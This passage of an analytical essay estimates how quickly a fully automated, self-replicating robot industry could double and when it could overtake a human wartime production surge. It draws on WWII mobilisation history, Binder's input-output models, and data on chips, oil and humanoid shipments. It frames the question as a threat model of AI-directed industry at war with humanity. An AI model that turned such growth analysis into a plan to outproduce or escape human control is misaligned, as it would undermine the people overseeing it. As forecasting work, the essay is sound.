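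American plans ran into these limits in 1942. The military services wanted to equip 14 million people and have enough weapons for a decisive invasion of Europe in 1943. By mid-1942, the government had issued war contracts worth more than the national product of 1941.

Kuznets, who worked for the War Production Board, studied whether the country could meet the targets. According to the Hoover Institution's review of Jim Lacey's *Keep From All Thoughtful Men*, a history of the dispute, he estimated how large the national product could become and how much of it civilians and civilian industry would need. He then looked separately at raw materials, factories and machine tools, and labour. His study was a much more detailed version of the ceiling formula. Edelstein (2001), in *The size of the U.S. armed forces during World War II*, notes that the methods for measuring a whole economy were still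 at an early stage.

Kuznets expected shortages of rubber, nickel, TNT and smokeless powder in 1942, and probably of aluminium too. He wrote that the munitions programme for 1943 "seems to be impossible" because there would be too little copper, zinc, nickel, rubber and other materials. Making enough of some machine tools to meet 1942 needs would take over two years. The combined demand for soldiers and workers also exceeded the labour supply, even with his deliberately low estimates of demand.

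Robert Nathan, who led the board's planning committee, concluded that the 1942 goals would have to stretch into 1943 and that a major invasion of Europe could not then take place before 1944. General Brehon Somervell, the army's chief supply officer, rejected this, calling the data unreliable and the differences between Kuznets's probabilities too small to justify changing the goals. He recommended that the report "be carefully hidden from the eyes of thoughtful men".

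Shortages in the summer and autumn of 1942 supported the economists' position. Scores of production lines, and perhaps hundreds, shut down for short periods because materials had run out, according to *Full Tide of War*, part of an official American history. In the compromise that followed, according to HistoryNet, the military accepted that its goals should not far exceed the estimated maximum output, and the board's chairman, Donald Nelson, agreed to a new system for distributing scarce metals.

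The revised goals may still have been too high. According to Time, Nelson reported that war production in 1942 had reached $59 billion, $9 billion below the original target. The target for 1943 was $106 billion, while the War Production Board's broadest series, at 1943 costs, comes to about $80 billion for that year. The two figures may not cover exactly the same things, but the gap is large.

The dispute is a reason to be cautious about announced targets when comparing wartime production with a robot industry, because governments can order weapons much faster than factories can produce them. A government could order a tenfold increase in drones within weeks and discover only later that the order required more motors or batteries than anyone could make.

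### Whether planning produced the surge

The new system for distributing metals was the Controlled Materials Plan. Previously, officials had given each contract a priority rating, and manufacturers had to fill the highest-rated orders first. Officials did not want to be blamed for late orders, so they gave more and more contracts the top rating, A-1, which soon meant very little. They then split A-1 into ten grades, from A-1-a to A-1-j, and later added still higher ratings.

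The plan replaced this contest with fixed amounts of steel, copper and aluminium. Agencies such as the army, the navy and the shipbuilding commission told the War Production Board how much of each metal they needed. The board compared the requests with the expected supply and gave each agency a monthly allotment. The agencies divided their allotments among their main contractors, who passed them on to subcontractors along with their orders. Each allotment had a number that worked like a ration ticket, and steel mills and other metal producers filled the orders that carried such a number.

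The metals had to be rationed because the agencies asked for more than was available. For the last quarter of 1943, they requested 19.6 million tons of carbon steel, while the board expected a supply of about 15.4 million. The agencies may have exaggerated their needs because they knew the board would cut their requests.

Landon-Lane and Rockoff found that American munitions output did not accelerate after the plan became compulsory in July 1943. Monthly output had already reached 86% of its wartime peak by then. Many of the ration tickets also went unused, which suggests that the metals were no longer very scarce. This evidence casts doubt on the view of many historians that the plan rescued American war production, although munitions output nearly doubled between 1942 and 1943.

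They argue that output rose slowly at first mainly because factories take time to build. They also argue that companies and workers rushed into munitions once the government offered generous, low-risk contracts, and they tentatively compare this to the California gold rush of 1849. Their evidence about timing strongly suggests that this particular plan didn't cause the surge. It doesn't rule out that better coordination in early 1942 would have helped, and the idle production lines suggest that it would have.

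An AI planner could speed up a mobilisation by avoiding contradictory orders and matching materials to factories much better than the officials of 1942 did. It would still have to wait for buildings and machine tools, unless it could also speed up their production.

### Shell production since the invasion of Ukraine

Artillery ammunition is the most useful recent comparison. Denain and Rivière estimate that American and European shell production had almost no growth before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine and then grew about 1.7-fold a year. At that rate, output doubles about every 16 months and rises 4.9-fold in three years.

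This puts shells inside the three- to tenfold range even though neither the United States nor the EU has converted its civilian economy to war. Shells were too small a part of total output for the economy-wide ceiling to limit them, so growth depended on how quickly governments placed orders and manufacturers added capacity. Full mobilisation might therefore raise output faster, although the multiple also looks large because production started low.

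Shells are simpler than guided missiles, which need electronics, rocket motors and many specialised parts, so shell output growing 1.7-fold a year is weak evidence that missile output could grow as fast. Small drones are easier to scale up than either, and Ukraine went from making them in artisan workshops to making more than two million a year.

### A tenfold gain from AI direction

Past surges depended on people to plan the work and do it. The one-time tenfold gain that Davidson and Hadshar expect from AI direction, in the Forethought note on the industrial explosion, is the product of three smaller gains:

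| Source of the gain | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2-fold |
| Better-run organisations | about 3-fold |
| More manual workers | about 2-fold |
| All three together | 12-fold, which they round to about 10 |

They say they are uncertain about the size of each gain, and the evidence behind them varies.

The gain from more productive workers has the most direct support. Davidson and Hadshar cite studies in which a firm's best workers produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as its average worker. American labourers also earn between $13 and $26 an hour, though some of that range must come from differences in local living costs and kinds of work. An AI could catch mistakes early, but it could not pass on another worker's strength or years of practice. Davidson and Hadshar still think it might help people outperform today's best workers.

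The estimated threefold gain from better organisation rests on the finding that top firms are about three times as productive as the average firm. It is less certain that AI direction could close this gap, because the best firms may have newer machines, better locations or products that sell for more. They may also employ better workers, in which case multiplying the first two gains counts part of the same improvement twice.

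The doubling in the number of manual workers is a judgement about how many people would leave office jobs that AI had taken over. About as many people would have to switch as already do physical work. The workforce of the American munitions industries more than doubled in three years, but many of the recruits came from unemployment or other manual jobs. An accountant who moved to a factory might learn quickly with an AI instructor but still be slower than someone used to the work.

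Output also rises less than proportionally with labour if the stock of machines is fixed. Suppose it rises with the two-thirds power of labour, a common simplification in economics. If twice as many workers were each twice as productive, effective labour would increase fourfold but output only 2.5-fold. If better organisation then tripled output, the total increase would be 7.6-fold. Running machines at night would make up some of the shortfall, but only in plants that do not already run around the clock.

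Materials could limit the gain more. An arms surge takes steel and energy from civilian production, which a tenfold rise in all physical output could not do, and American steel production did not even double during the war. AI direction might also help mines and mills, but they would have to expand along with everything else.

The tenfold figure is therefore better treated as an optimistic case than a central estimate. If each of the three gains were only 1.5-fold, the total would be 3.4-fold. Either figure would come on top of the increase from shifting output to arms. If the robot industry doubles every six months, a 3.4-fold gain on the human side would delay the crossover by about ten and a half months, roughly half the delay from a tenfold gain. People would get this extra time only if the AI directing their factories worked for them.

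## How fast a robot industry could double, and for how long

Nobody has seen a self-replicating industry double, so estimates of its doubling time start from how quickly today's factories and machines produce value, then adjust for automation. Past growth is only a loose guide. According to Forethought, the number of robots in the world most recently took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have each doubled about every two years.

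### Two rough calculations

Davidson and Hadshar reach their figure of about a year in two ways. The first compares the value of factories and machines with the value they produce. In 2022, American manufacturers produced $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital. (The note prints billions, which must be an error, but the ratio is the same.) At that rate, manufacturing takes about 2.1 years to produce value equal to its capital.

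Strictly, this is a payback time. If manufacturers turned all their output into new capital that started work at once, capital would grow at a continuous rate of 2.6 ÷ 5.4, or 0.48 a year, and double in 1.4 years. That is ln 2, or 69%, of the payback time, for the same reason that doubling takes 0.69 of a building cycle when every part starts work at once. If 9% of the capital wore out each year, growth would fall to 0.39 a year and doubling would take 1.8 years.

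Davidson and Hadshar make three corrections. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which lengthens the doubling time a little. The ratio also ignores the cost of labour, which is very roughly half the cost of producing physical capital, but they expect automated factories to make up for this by running day and night. Finally, they think management by superhuman AI might shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four, which brings the estimate down to a year or less. Without this last correction, which rests on their judgement about AI, the estimate would stay near two years.

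Their second calculation estimates how soon a humanoid robot would pay for itself. An American manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that works three times as many hours and is twice as productive would do $240,000 worth of work a year. If it cost $100,000, it would pay for itself in five months.

They then lengthen this doubling time, partly because, as Shulman pointed out, a fast-growing industry can't spread the cost of its factories over ten years. It would also have to build those factories in weeks instead of a year or two. Both problems mostly disappear at a doubling time of two years. At that pace, factories cost five times as much per robot as they do now, but a robot does nearly five times as much work in two years as in five months. This suggests a doubling time of one to two years, or about half that if AI also replaces the engineers and managers whose pay is part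 of a robot's price.

Davidson and Hadshar give the second calculation less weight. They end their appendix by estimating early doubling times "on the order of a few years", longer than the figure in the main text. "About a year" is therefore a rough central guess, and two or three years would also be consistent with their reasoning.

Robots could also multiply faster than they pay for themselves. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) similarly estimates a payback time of under six months, but notes that such high returns would attract outside money. The number of robots could then grow as fast as factories could build them, until the market was saturated. Like the trade in *AI 2027*, outside money would help most while the robot industry was small, and only if people were willing to invest.

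### Tracking what each industry needs

Both calculations treat all capital as interchangeable, so a dollar's worth of bakery ovens counts the same as a dollar's worth of machine tools, even though ovens can't help build a factory. *The AI Industrial Explosion* avoids this problem by using input-output tables, the official accounts of what every industry buys from every other.

For each industry, Binder needs three sets of numbers. One gives the materials it uses up for each unit of output, such as the steel in a car. Another gives the buildings and equipment it must hold to produce that unit every year. The third gives how much of that capital wears out each year. If nobody consumes anything, each good has only three uses:

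**output = materials used up + replacements for worn-out capital + new capital**

An industry that grows at a rate g must add new capital equal to g times what it already has. The maximum growth rate, or von Neumann growth rate, is the largest g at which the industry can do this for every good at once.

A small example shows how this works. Suppose an economy makes only steel and machines:

- Making one machine uses up half a ton of steel.
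- Steelmakers need two machines for every ton they make a year.
- Machine makers need one machine for every machine they make a year.
- A tenth of all machines wear out each year.

To make 100 machines a year, this economy needs 50 tons of steel. The steelmakers need 100 machines and the machine makers another 100, for a total of 200. Of the 100 new machines, 20 replace worn-out ones and 80 add to the stock. The economy grows at 80 ÷ 200, or 0.4 a year, and doubles in 1.7 years.

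Growth depends on how the machines are divided between industries. If steelmakers had 150 of the 200 machines, they would make 75 tons of steel, but the machine makers, with the other 50, could build only 50 new machines, using 25 tons. After replacing 20 worn-out machines, the economy would grow at just 0.15 a year until it corrected the mix. Binder's figures assume the mix is already right, so they leave out the slow start described earlier.

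Longer hours matter even more. If every plant ran twice as long, the same 200 machines would produce 200 new ones a year. With 20 still wearing out, growth would rise to 0.9 a year and doubling would take nine months. But replacing the workers would require robots and computers, which also have to be built. If these were equal to another 40 machines, the stock would be 240, of which 24 would wear out each year, and growth at ordinary hours would fall from 0.4 to 0.32.

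Binder does this for 398 American industries, using tables from 2017, and adds one industry that makes robots and another that runs data centres. In his central case, a robot body costs $30,000 and does the work of about four full-time employees because it works around the clock. An eight-chip AI server, with its share of the data centre, costs $425,000 and replaces about 130 workers. The estimate of 130 workers assumes that AI needs about as much computing power as one estimate for the human brain, a figure that could be wrong by a factor of a hundred in either direction.

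### About a year with today's methods

With these costs included, the maximum growth rate is 0.56 a year if plants keep their current hours and 0.79 if they run around the clock with realistic stops for maintenance. The crossover dates given earlier used rates of 0.61 and 1.38, which leave out the cost of labour. The table converts Binder's results into doubling times in years. Each row includes the costs in the rows above it.

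| What the estimate includes | Current hours | Around the clock, with maintenance | Every hour of the week, no stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Robots and computers at central cost | 1.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| More expensive mining and energy | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Delays in construction and delivery | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |
| Consumption by people | 3.0 | 2.2 | 1.2 |

If robots and computers cost ten times as much as in the central case, a plant running around the clock would double in 1.5 years instead of 0.9. With construction and delivery delays but no increase in mining costs, the growth rate is about 0.63 to 0.68, depending on how Binder models the delays, so doubling takes 12 to 13 months. The last row uses a standard economic model of how much people choose to save, which wouldn't apply to a robot industry with no people to support.

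Results are similar for other rich countries. With less detailed tables and labour assumed to be free, the doubling time is 1.8 years in Germany, 1.3 in the United States and 1.0 in France. Binder found no reliable tables for China.

All these figures assume full automation, meaning that robots and AI do every job in the industries the growth depends on, and no other new technology. Such robots and AI don't exist yet, so "today's methods" means today's mines, mills and machine tools, run by future robots and AI.

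Cleaner energy would slow the growth. If the whole economy ran on solar power with four hours of battery storage, at the costs expected for 2030, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.45 per year with plants running around the clock, and doubling would take about a year and a half. With nuclear power, the rate would be 0.50. The solar estimate is probably too optimistic because four hours of storage isn't enough to keep factories running through the night, an objection that one reader raised and Binder accepted.

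Binder's approach is much better evidence than a payback time for a single robot, because it counts the whole supply chain. One weakness is that the government reports capital for only about 70 broad groups of industries, so a chip factory gets the same ratio of capital to output as other electronics plants. Another is that the tables are in dollars, and prices would change enormously in an economy that was mostly machine shops and building sites, where machinery would grow from about 1% of output to 17%.

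### Why delays limit the doubling time

The effect of construction delays grows quickly as the doubling time shrinks. Suppose an industry produces k units of new capital a year for each unit it has, and new capital starts work after a delay of L years. The capital that starts work today left the factory L years ago, when the industry was smaller by a factor of 2^(L/D). The industry therefore grows at k ÷ 2^(L/D) instead of k. Its growth rate is also ln 2 ÷ D, so to double every D years it needs

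**k = (ln 2 ÷ D) × 2^(L/D)**

With a delay of one doubling time, the industry must be twice as productive as it would be with no delay, and with a delay of four doubling times, sixteen times as productive. The table compares the required productivity with Binder's rate of 0.79 for plants that run around the clock, treating all capital as a single good.

| Doubling time | Delay of 1 month | Delay of 3 months | Delay of 6 months |
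|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 0.9 times | 1.0 times | 1.2 times |
| 6 months | 2.0 times | 2.5 times | 3.5 times |
| 3 months | 4.4 times | 7.0 times | 14 times |
| 1 month | 21 times | 84 times | 670 times |

A productive enough industry could double in any given time despite delays, but each further gain in productivity helps much less. With a delay of one year, an industry with a k of 0.8 doubles in 17 months. A tenfold increase in productivity shortens that to 5.2 months, and a hundredfold increase shortens it only to 2.6 months. To double in weeks, an industry would have to build faster as well as produce more.

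Tesla built its Shanghai factory in 168 days, but most factories take one to two years. The average delay between installing materials and starting production is about half the construction time, because builders install the materials gradually. Binder thinks robot crews working day and night might finish a factory in three to six months, for an average delay of two or three months. That delay would have little effect on an industry that doubled once a year, but it would seriously slow one that could otherwise double every month.

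### Four to eight months with better use of existing methods

American factories use a lot of machinery because American workers are expensive. If robots did the same work at about 8% of today's wages, other ways of producing things would make more sense. In the third part of his series, Binder asks how much faster an automated economy could grow if it changed its methods but used only technology that exists or has existed. He considers several changes:

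- It would not need offices, payroll departments or driver's cabs. With fast construction, leaving these out raises the growth rate to 0.88 a year.
- AI could manage average plants more like the best ones. A plant in the top tenth produces about 50% more from the same inputs than the average plant, and Binder assumes AI could close about a third of that gap.
- Equipment could be cheaper and wear out sooner. A machine that lasts 30 years is a poor investment in an economy that doubles every year, because by the end of its life the economy would be a billion times larger.
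- Plants could use more robot labour and less specialised machinery.

Together these changes give a growth rate of about 1.3 to 1.4, or a doubling time of about six months.

Binder also looked at older American production methods. The maximum growth rate of the American economy has more than halved since 1947, because companies replaced workers with machines and so needed more capital for each ton of steel or aluminium. A robot industry with cheap labour could return to the older methods. When Binder uses the best recipe from 1947, 1963, 1972, 1987 or 2017 for the goods he can compare, and adds the first three changes above, the rate rises to between 1.7 and 1.8 a year. His overall central estimate is 1 to 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months.

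The slower end of this range is more convincing. Using only the most comparable old recipes and leaving out what only human workers need, such as offices, gives a growth rate of 1.12 a year, or a doubling time of about seven and a half months. A factory without people could clearly do without these things. The faster results depend on combining several uncertain gains. For the cheaper equipment, Binder relied on an AI model's untested engineering estimates of how much lighter each kind could be. The range also assumes that nobody has to wait for permits and that every builder matches the fastest construction on record.

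### Weeks with new technology

In the fourth part, Binder drops the restriction to existing technology and looks at energy, the slowest part of an automated economy to reproduce. With today's solar panels, the electricity industry would take about 1.6 years to produce enough to replace its own capital.

Most of a solar panel's weight helps it survive outdoors for decades. Binder designs one that lasts a year. It is a thin plastic film with two light-absorbing layers of perovskite, a crystal that companies don't yet use in solar panels on a large scale. Robots would unroll the film on the ground and staple it down. Batteries made mostly of iron ore would store power for the night. This system, including a 1,000 km transmission line, would take about ten days to produce the energy used to make it.

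The factories that make the film, wires and batteries also take energy to build. When that energy is included, the energy system would need at least about 13 days to double, or 16 with delays in processing and construction. Across several versions of the design, the minimum ranges from about ten days to a month.

This limit applies to energy alone. In Binder's model of today's industry, making energy free would cut the doubling time for the whole economy only from about seven months to five and a half, because machine tools and steel would then limit growth. Industry could double in weeks only if robots, trucks, machine tools and chips all improved about as much as solar power. Binder thinks mining and smelting are unlikely to be serious obstacles but is less sure about complex machinery. Some of the energy technology is also unproven. One battery catalyst has lasted only hundreds of hours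 in tests, but the design requires it to last a year.

Smaller machines might also shorten the doubling time. An engineer who responded to Binder's series estimated that the industry could double in about five weeks, mainly by building everything at a fifth of its normal size, since most processes run faster at a smaller scale. Heating and electric motors are exceptions.

Davidson and Hadshar use biology to set an upper limit on how fast a robot industry could double. Fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks, so physics allows complicated things with brains to copy themselves that fast. But rats grow by eating food that other organisms have made, while a robot industry would have to build infrastructure such as steel mills first.

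### Growth with a ceiling

The crossover formula assumes that the doublings continue. Real growth eventually slows as space, materials or something else runs short. The simplest way to model this is the logistic curve, in which the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the available room the industry has used:

**growth rate at size x = g × (1 − x/C)**

Here C is the ceiling, measured like x as a multiple of human output before the surge. The industry grows almost exponentially while it is small, at half its original rate when it reaches half the ceiling, and hardly at all near the top. It matches a completed surge after

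**t = D × log₂[(M/s) × (C − s)/(C − M)]**

where D is the doubling time at the start. The first fraction is the same as before, and the second adds the delay from slowing growth. If C is equal to M or lower, the formula has no answer, because the robot industry levels off before it reaches the top of the surge. It never overtakes, however fast it doubled at first.

A ceiling on robot output makes little difference to when the crossover comes if it is well above the surge. With a 1% start, a six-month doubling time and a tenfold surge, the crossover comes after 4.98 years with no ceiling. A ceiling of 100 times ordinary human output delays it by less than a month, a ceiling of 20 times by six months, and a ceiling of 11 times, just above the surge, by 21 months.

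The robot industry may not need to grow very large to win an arms race, though. American military spending in the Second World War peaked at about 60% of the country's prewar output. A robot industry that put everything into arms could match a surge on that scale once its output passed 60% of ordinary human output. To overtake the whole human economy during a surge, it would need to reach about 1.4 times ordinary output. Limits on growth that appear only when the economy is five or ten times its present size would come too late to keep the human side ahead.

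Robots that build robots increase their numbers only if each one helps produce more than one successor before it retires. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) models humanoid robots as a population. If robots last five years and each adds 0.15 new robots a year, the population shrinks. At 0.3 a year it grows, but only by 10% a year, so doubling takes almost seven years. In the model, output per robot can fall as numbers rise, and when this effect is weak, the population follows a logistic curve.

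Zaccone and colleagues also use a scenario without self-replication, in which people build the robots. The number of robots rises from about 10,000 in 2025 to a billion in 2050, doubling every 18 months on average. This rate reflects a market starting from almost nothing, so it is weak evidence of how fast steel mills and power stations could multiply.

### Oil and metals

Oil would be the first major resource to run short. Binder estimates that the world has used about 1,570 billion barrels and could still recover about 1,500 billion. Roughly a third of the oil used so far went into building the machines, roads and buildings that exist today. The remaining oil is enough to double that capital, which would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels including the fuel burned during construction, but not to make it five times as large, which would take at least 2,500 billion.

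An industry could switch to other energy sources before that point. Natural gas could support an economy eight to ten times the size of today's, and coal a much larger one, with terrible damage to the climate. Solar or nuclear power would let growth continue with a doubling time of about a year and a half. If the industry stayed with oil and gas, and extracting them took five times as much equipment, the growth rate would fall from 0.79 to 0.58. A robot industry as large as today's economy, alongside a human economy of ordinary size, would amount to only the first doubling of today's economy.

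Metals are less of a problem. Miners have used the best copper deposits, and the typical ore is now about 0.5% copper, down from 2% in 1900. Halving the copper content means digging up and crushing twice as much rock for each ton of copper. Binder estimates that copper mining would need 1.4 times as much equipment per ton if the economy doubled, and 3.3 times as much if it grew tenfold. Soon after that, the cost of mining copper could jump, because in rock with less than about 0.1% copper the copper atoms are locked inside other minerals. But aluminium can replace copper in most wiring, and iron is plentiful. Even if copper, nickel, lead and zinc mining needed twenty times as much equipment, the growth rate would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75.

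New mines take a long time to open, however. A critic of Forethought's estimate pointed out that exploration and planning often take more than a decade, followed by two or three years of construction. One reply was that a three-year construction time doesn't mean a three-year doubling time. An industry that doubled every year could start building eight times as many mines as it currently needed, and they would be ready three years later, when it was eight times as large. This follows from the formula for delays, and the industry could spare the resources because mines are a small part of total capital. Finding the ore and getting access to the land would be harder to plan around, especially for an industry that people were trying to stop.

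Sunlight would limit growth only much later, about ten doublings beyond the size of today's economy by Shulman's figures.

### Chips

Advanced computer chips could slow growth much earlier. In a discussion of Binder's first post, one commenter thought it plausible that the industry couldn't double its production of the most advanced chips every year with current technology. The problem might not appear until the fourth doubling.

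Binder, writing as djbinder, replied that chips would be only a small part of the capital an automated economy needed, even with pessimistic assumptions about their cost, and that the economy could make up for slow chip factories by building more of them earlier. He admitted that he hadn't studied the question in detail and that a shortage might not show up in his broad industry groups. He said growth could slow a lot if AI needed a thousand times as much computing power as he assumed, though he expected the cost to fall quickly.

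The other commenter wasn't convinced that money could expand such a complicated industry so fast. The chip's small share of a robot's total cost is weak reassurance, because if the robot can't work without the chip, a chip shortage can still hold up production.

Recent figures support the worry. ASML, a Dutch company, makes most of the machines that print circuits on advanced chips. In July, Sterling and Vifflin (2026) reported in *ASML capacity upgrade soothes AI chip bottleneck fears* that ASML planned to raise its capacity by 30% in each of the next two years. At that pace, its capacity would double in 2.6 years. *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (Evertiq, 2026) reported that by October the company expected even this increase to fall short of demand in those years and was looking for ways to expand further.

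Suppose a robot industry starts at 1% of human output and doubles every year. It would catch up with a tenfold surge in human output after ten doublings, or 10 years. If it ran short of chips after four doublings and could then grow only as fast as ASML's planned capacity, the last six doublings would take nearly 16 years instead of six, and catching up would take about 20 years in total.

ASML plans for ordinary customers, so its plans don't show how fast an all-out effort could go. Better software could also let the same chips control more robots. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. If the computing power each robot needs halved every year while chip production grew by 30%, the number of robots the new chips could control would rise 2.6-fold a year. That would be enough for annual doubling, but it depends on continued technical progress,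 which Binder's one-year estimate was meant not to rely on. In a conflict, the robot industry might also lose access to ASML's machines.

### Jobs that robots can't do

Most economists expect much less from AI. Daron Acemoglu's well-known estimate is that it will add less than 0.1 percentage points a year to productivity growth over the next decade. Binder objects that this estimate largely assumes AI won't improve beyond its 2023 abilities. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) makes a stronger case for slow growth, because it allows machines to keep improving and to take over more and more tasks.

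They argue that tasks are "weak links". Making a product takes many steps, and doing one of them extremely well can't make up for doing another badly. In a simple version of their model with two tasks, output is 1 ÷ (1/a + 1/b), where a and b are the amounts of each task. If both are 2, output is 1. If machines raise the first to 200 while the second, still done by people, stays at 2, output rises to only 1.98. Even an unlimited amount of the first task could not raise output above 2.

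Jones and Tonetti find in American data that machines have improved at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks they do. But if companies had automated no new tasks after 1950, 87% of the productivity growth since then would not have happened. Better machines did little for growth unless they also took on new tasks. The economy could therefore have very capable AI for decades and still grow slowly, because the tasks that were hardest to automate would hold it back.

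If past patterns continue, the paper projects that economic growth will reach only 2.5% a year by 2075. If the whole economy instead automates as quickly as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060. The paper is preliminary, and it relies on asking ChatGPT which tasks companies had automated and when, a step it describes as "heroic".

Binder replies that many of the jobs that are hardest to automate, such as babysitting, have nothing to do with building factories, so physical output could double every year even if total GDP grew much more slowly. Binder also argues that people who lose their jobs to machines could move to the tasks that remain. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the existing workforce could support up to twenty times as much production.

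The second reply works for a whole country but not for a small robot industry. Suppose an industry with 1% of human output also employs 1% of human workers. If it puts all of them on the one task in twenty that robots can't do, it can grow to 20% of human output before it needs more people. It could hire them in peacetime. If it couldn't, it would stay at 20% and never overtake even ordinary human production. An industry at war with humanity would have no human workers, so a single essential task that robots couldn't do would stop it once its stocks ran out.

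The two sides agree more than their forecasts suggest. In Jones and Tonetti's model, growth also explodes once machines can do the last of the tasks. Binder accepts that economists may be right to expect slow growth, but says this amounts to predicting that full automation won't happen, which is a claim about technology rather than economics. Someone who shared a Forethought podcast episode with Binder wrote that his work showed that an industrial explosion was possible, but very little about how likely it was. That assessment is fair, because input-output tables can show how fast a fully automated industry would grow, but not when robots will be able to do jobs such as repairing a blast furnace.

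### What each doubling time requires

The table lists the assumptions behind each range of doubling times. It also gives the crossover for a robot industry that starts at 1% of human output, compared with a tenfold surge over three years. Every range requires full automation of the industries involved.

| Doubling time | Further assumptions | Crossover |
|---|---|---|
| About 2 years | Today's methods, with people consuming much of the output | 20 years |
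| 12 to 18 months | Today's methods, with nearly everything reinvested; the slower end if it runs on solar or nuclear power | 10 to 15 years |
| 4 to 8 months | Existing methods redesigned for cheap robot labour, cheaper equipment and very fast construction | 3.3 to 6.6 years |
| 2 to 4 weeks | New technology in energy, machinery, robots and chips, with delays of days | 3 to 7 months |

A doubling time of about a year is the best-supported estimate for an industry that is already fully automated and has the right mix of machines. Two quite different methods give this figure, although Davidson and Hadshar reach it only by including gains from AI management.

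A six-month doubling time is plausible without any new inventions beyond the robots and AI, but several of Binder's uncertain improvements would have to work together. Three months, the fastest doubling time used in the crossover tables, is slightly beyond the fast end of his range. With an average delay of three months, industry would have to produce new capital seven times as fast as American plants could by running around the clock. Better management and older recipes provide perhaps a third of that increase on a logarithmic scale. New technology would have to provide the rest in every essential industry, because a robot factory that needs chips from a plant that takes two years to build gains little from solar panels that double in two weeks.

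## How small the starting base is and how long it takes to start growing

The crossover dates above are based on starting shares of 0.1%, 1% and 10%. Nobody has built a self-replicating industry, so which share is realistic depends on which of today's machines count as its beginnings.

### What to count

The most generous measure compares robots with workers. The International Federation of Robotics (IFR, 2026) reports that factories worldwide average 152 industrial robots for every 10,000 employees, or about 1.5%.

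Industrial robots make up a very small share of the world's capital. IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) counts 5 million in operation. At $30,000 each, the price Binder assumes for a mass-produced robot body, they would be worth $150 billion, about 0.04% of the $400 trillion of physical capital in Davidson's example of a company that outgrows the world. Most of the rest is buildings, mines, power plants, roads and other machines, and a robot industry would need its own versions of many of these.

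The strictest measure of the starting base is the share of factories that, along with their suppliers, could keep running without people. That share is zero today and could stay there for years, then jump once robots could do every essential task, because much of the equipment would already be in place.

The gap between 1.5% and 0.04% is 5.3 doublings, which moves the crossover by more than six years at a growth rate of 0.56 a year, Binder's central estimate for plants that keep their current hours. The share of capital is the better guide because the formulas compare output, and a robot produces nothing without a factory, materials and power.

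### How many robots the world makes

Denain and Rivière estimated production in 2025 for five types of robot, with doubling times based on the trend since 2022.

| Type | Made in 2025 | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | about 16,000 | 6 months |
| Four-legged robots | about 81,000 | 10 months |
| Robotic arms | about 570,000 | about 8 years |
| Drones | about 16 million | 2.7 years |
| Wheeled robots | about 33 million | 3.5 years |

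Together these come to roughly 50 million robots, about 3,000 times the number of humanoids. But most of the wheeled ones are vacuum cleaners, which can't build anything.

Humanoid production has kept growing quickly. Counterpoint Research's *Global Humanoid Robot Shipments Soar Nearly 300 Percent YoY in H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 22,000 humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. DIGITIMES's *全球人形機器人3Q26出貨量突破1.6萬台 中國雙雄穩居市佔領頭羊* (2026) gives Counterpoint's third-quarter figure of more than 16,000, which brings the nine-month total above 38,000. The increase from the first half to the third quarter implies a doubling time of about eight months, a little longer than in the earlier trend.

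Counts of humanoid robot shipments for the same half-year differ by more than a factor of two. TechNode's *Chinese Makers Accounted for More Than 97% of Global Humanoid Robot Shipments* (2026) gives a world total of about 19,100, while 廖 (2026), in *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push*, reports that the head of a Chinese industry body put China's shipments alone at more than 40,000. The two counts may cover different kinds of machine. A twofold difference in the starting count shifts the crossover by only one doubling time.

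Forecasts have also risen quickly. According to a news item from the Shanghai Stock Exchange (2026), the bank Morgan Stanley expected China to ship 14,000 humanoids in 2026, then raised its forecast to 28,000 and, in June, to 50,000. But the market research firm IDC (2026) expects growth to slow. It counts more than 18,000 humanoids shipped worldwide in 2025 and forecasts 510,000 in 2030, which means annual shipments would double about once a year.

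Installations of the robots that already do most of the factory work are growing much more slowly. IFR reports that factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than the year before. At that rate, yearly installations double in about six and a half years. China accounted for 354,000 of them, or 59%, according to Global Times' *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026). Sales of professional service robots, such as those that move goods around warehouses, grew by 24% to almost 250,000, a rate at which they double in just over three years.

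### Why fast humanoid growth is not self-replication

In a self-replicating industry, growth depends on what the existing robots can build. Humanoid production currently depends on how many robots people order and how many factories they build and staff. If every humanoid stopped working tomorrow, manufacturers could still make about as many next month.

Most humanoid robots aren't doing factory work. According to Counterpoint Research, more than 60% of those shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, research and the collection of training data. Manufacturing took 13% and warehouses and logistics 5%, together about 4,000 robots. Denain and Rivière think the six-month doubling time is probably anomalous, because production started from a few hundred robots and most buyers don't want humanoids for productive work. They consider the trend for four-legged robots more reliable,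 since companies use those for inspection and security.

Some humanoids have started doing production work. The Chinese manufacturer AgiBot said its first factory workstation took about four months to go live, while later copies took one to two weeks (Shanghai Municipal Government, *Humanoid robots to see 'large-scale deployment'*, 2026). This suggests that once robots can do a job in one factory, they could quickly spread to similar jobs.

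Putting humanoids on their own assembly lines would barely change the growth rate, though, because final assembly needs so little labour. Denain and Rivière estimate that making 10 million humanoids a year would require 40,000 to 120,000 operating staff. If humanoids could do those jobs as well as people, about 1% of one year's production could replace the entire staff. For growth to speed up much, robots would also have to make the gears, motors and steel, generate the electricity, and build the factories.

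### Factories and gears

Factory construction causes the first delay. In China it takes 6 to 9 months at best, but Denain and Rivière add that 10 to 12 months is more usual. Their main example of a fast project is Tesla's Shanghai plant, which went from groundbreaking to trial production in eight months. A new plant in the West would take at least two years, but converting an existing one is faster. Ford took 8 to 10 months to convert a 3-million-square-foot plant in Louisville to electric vehicles.

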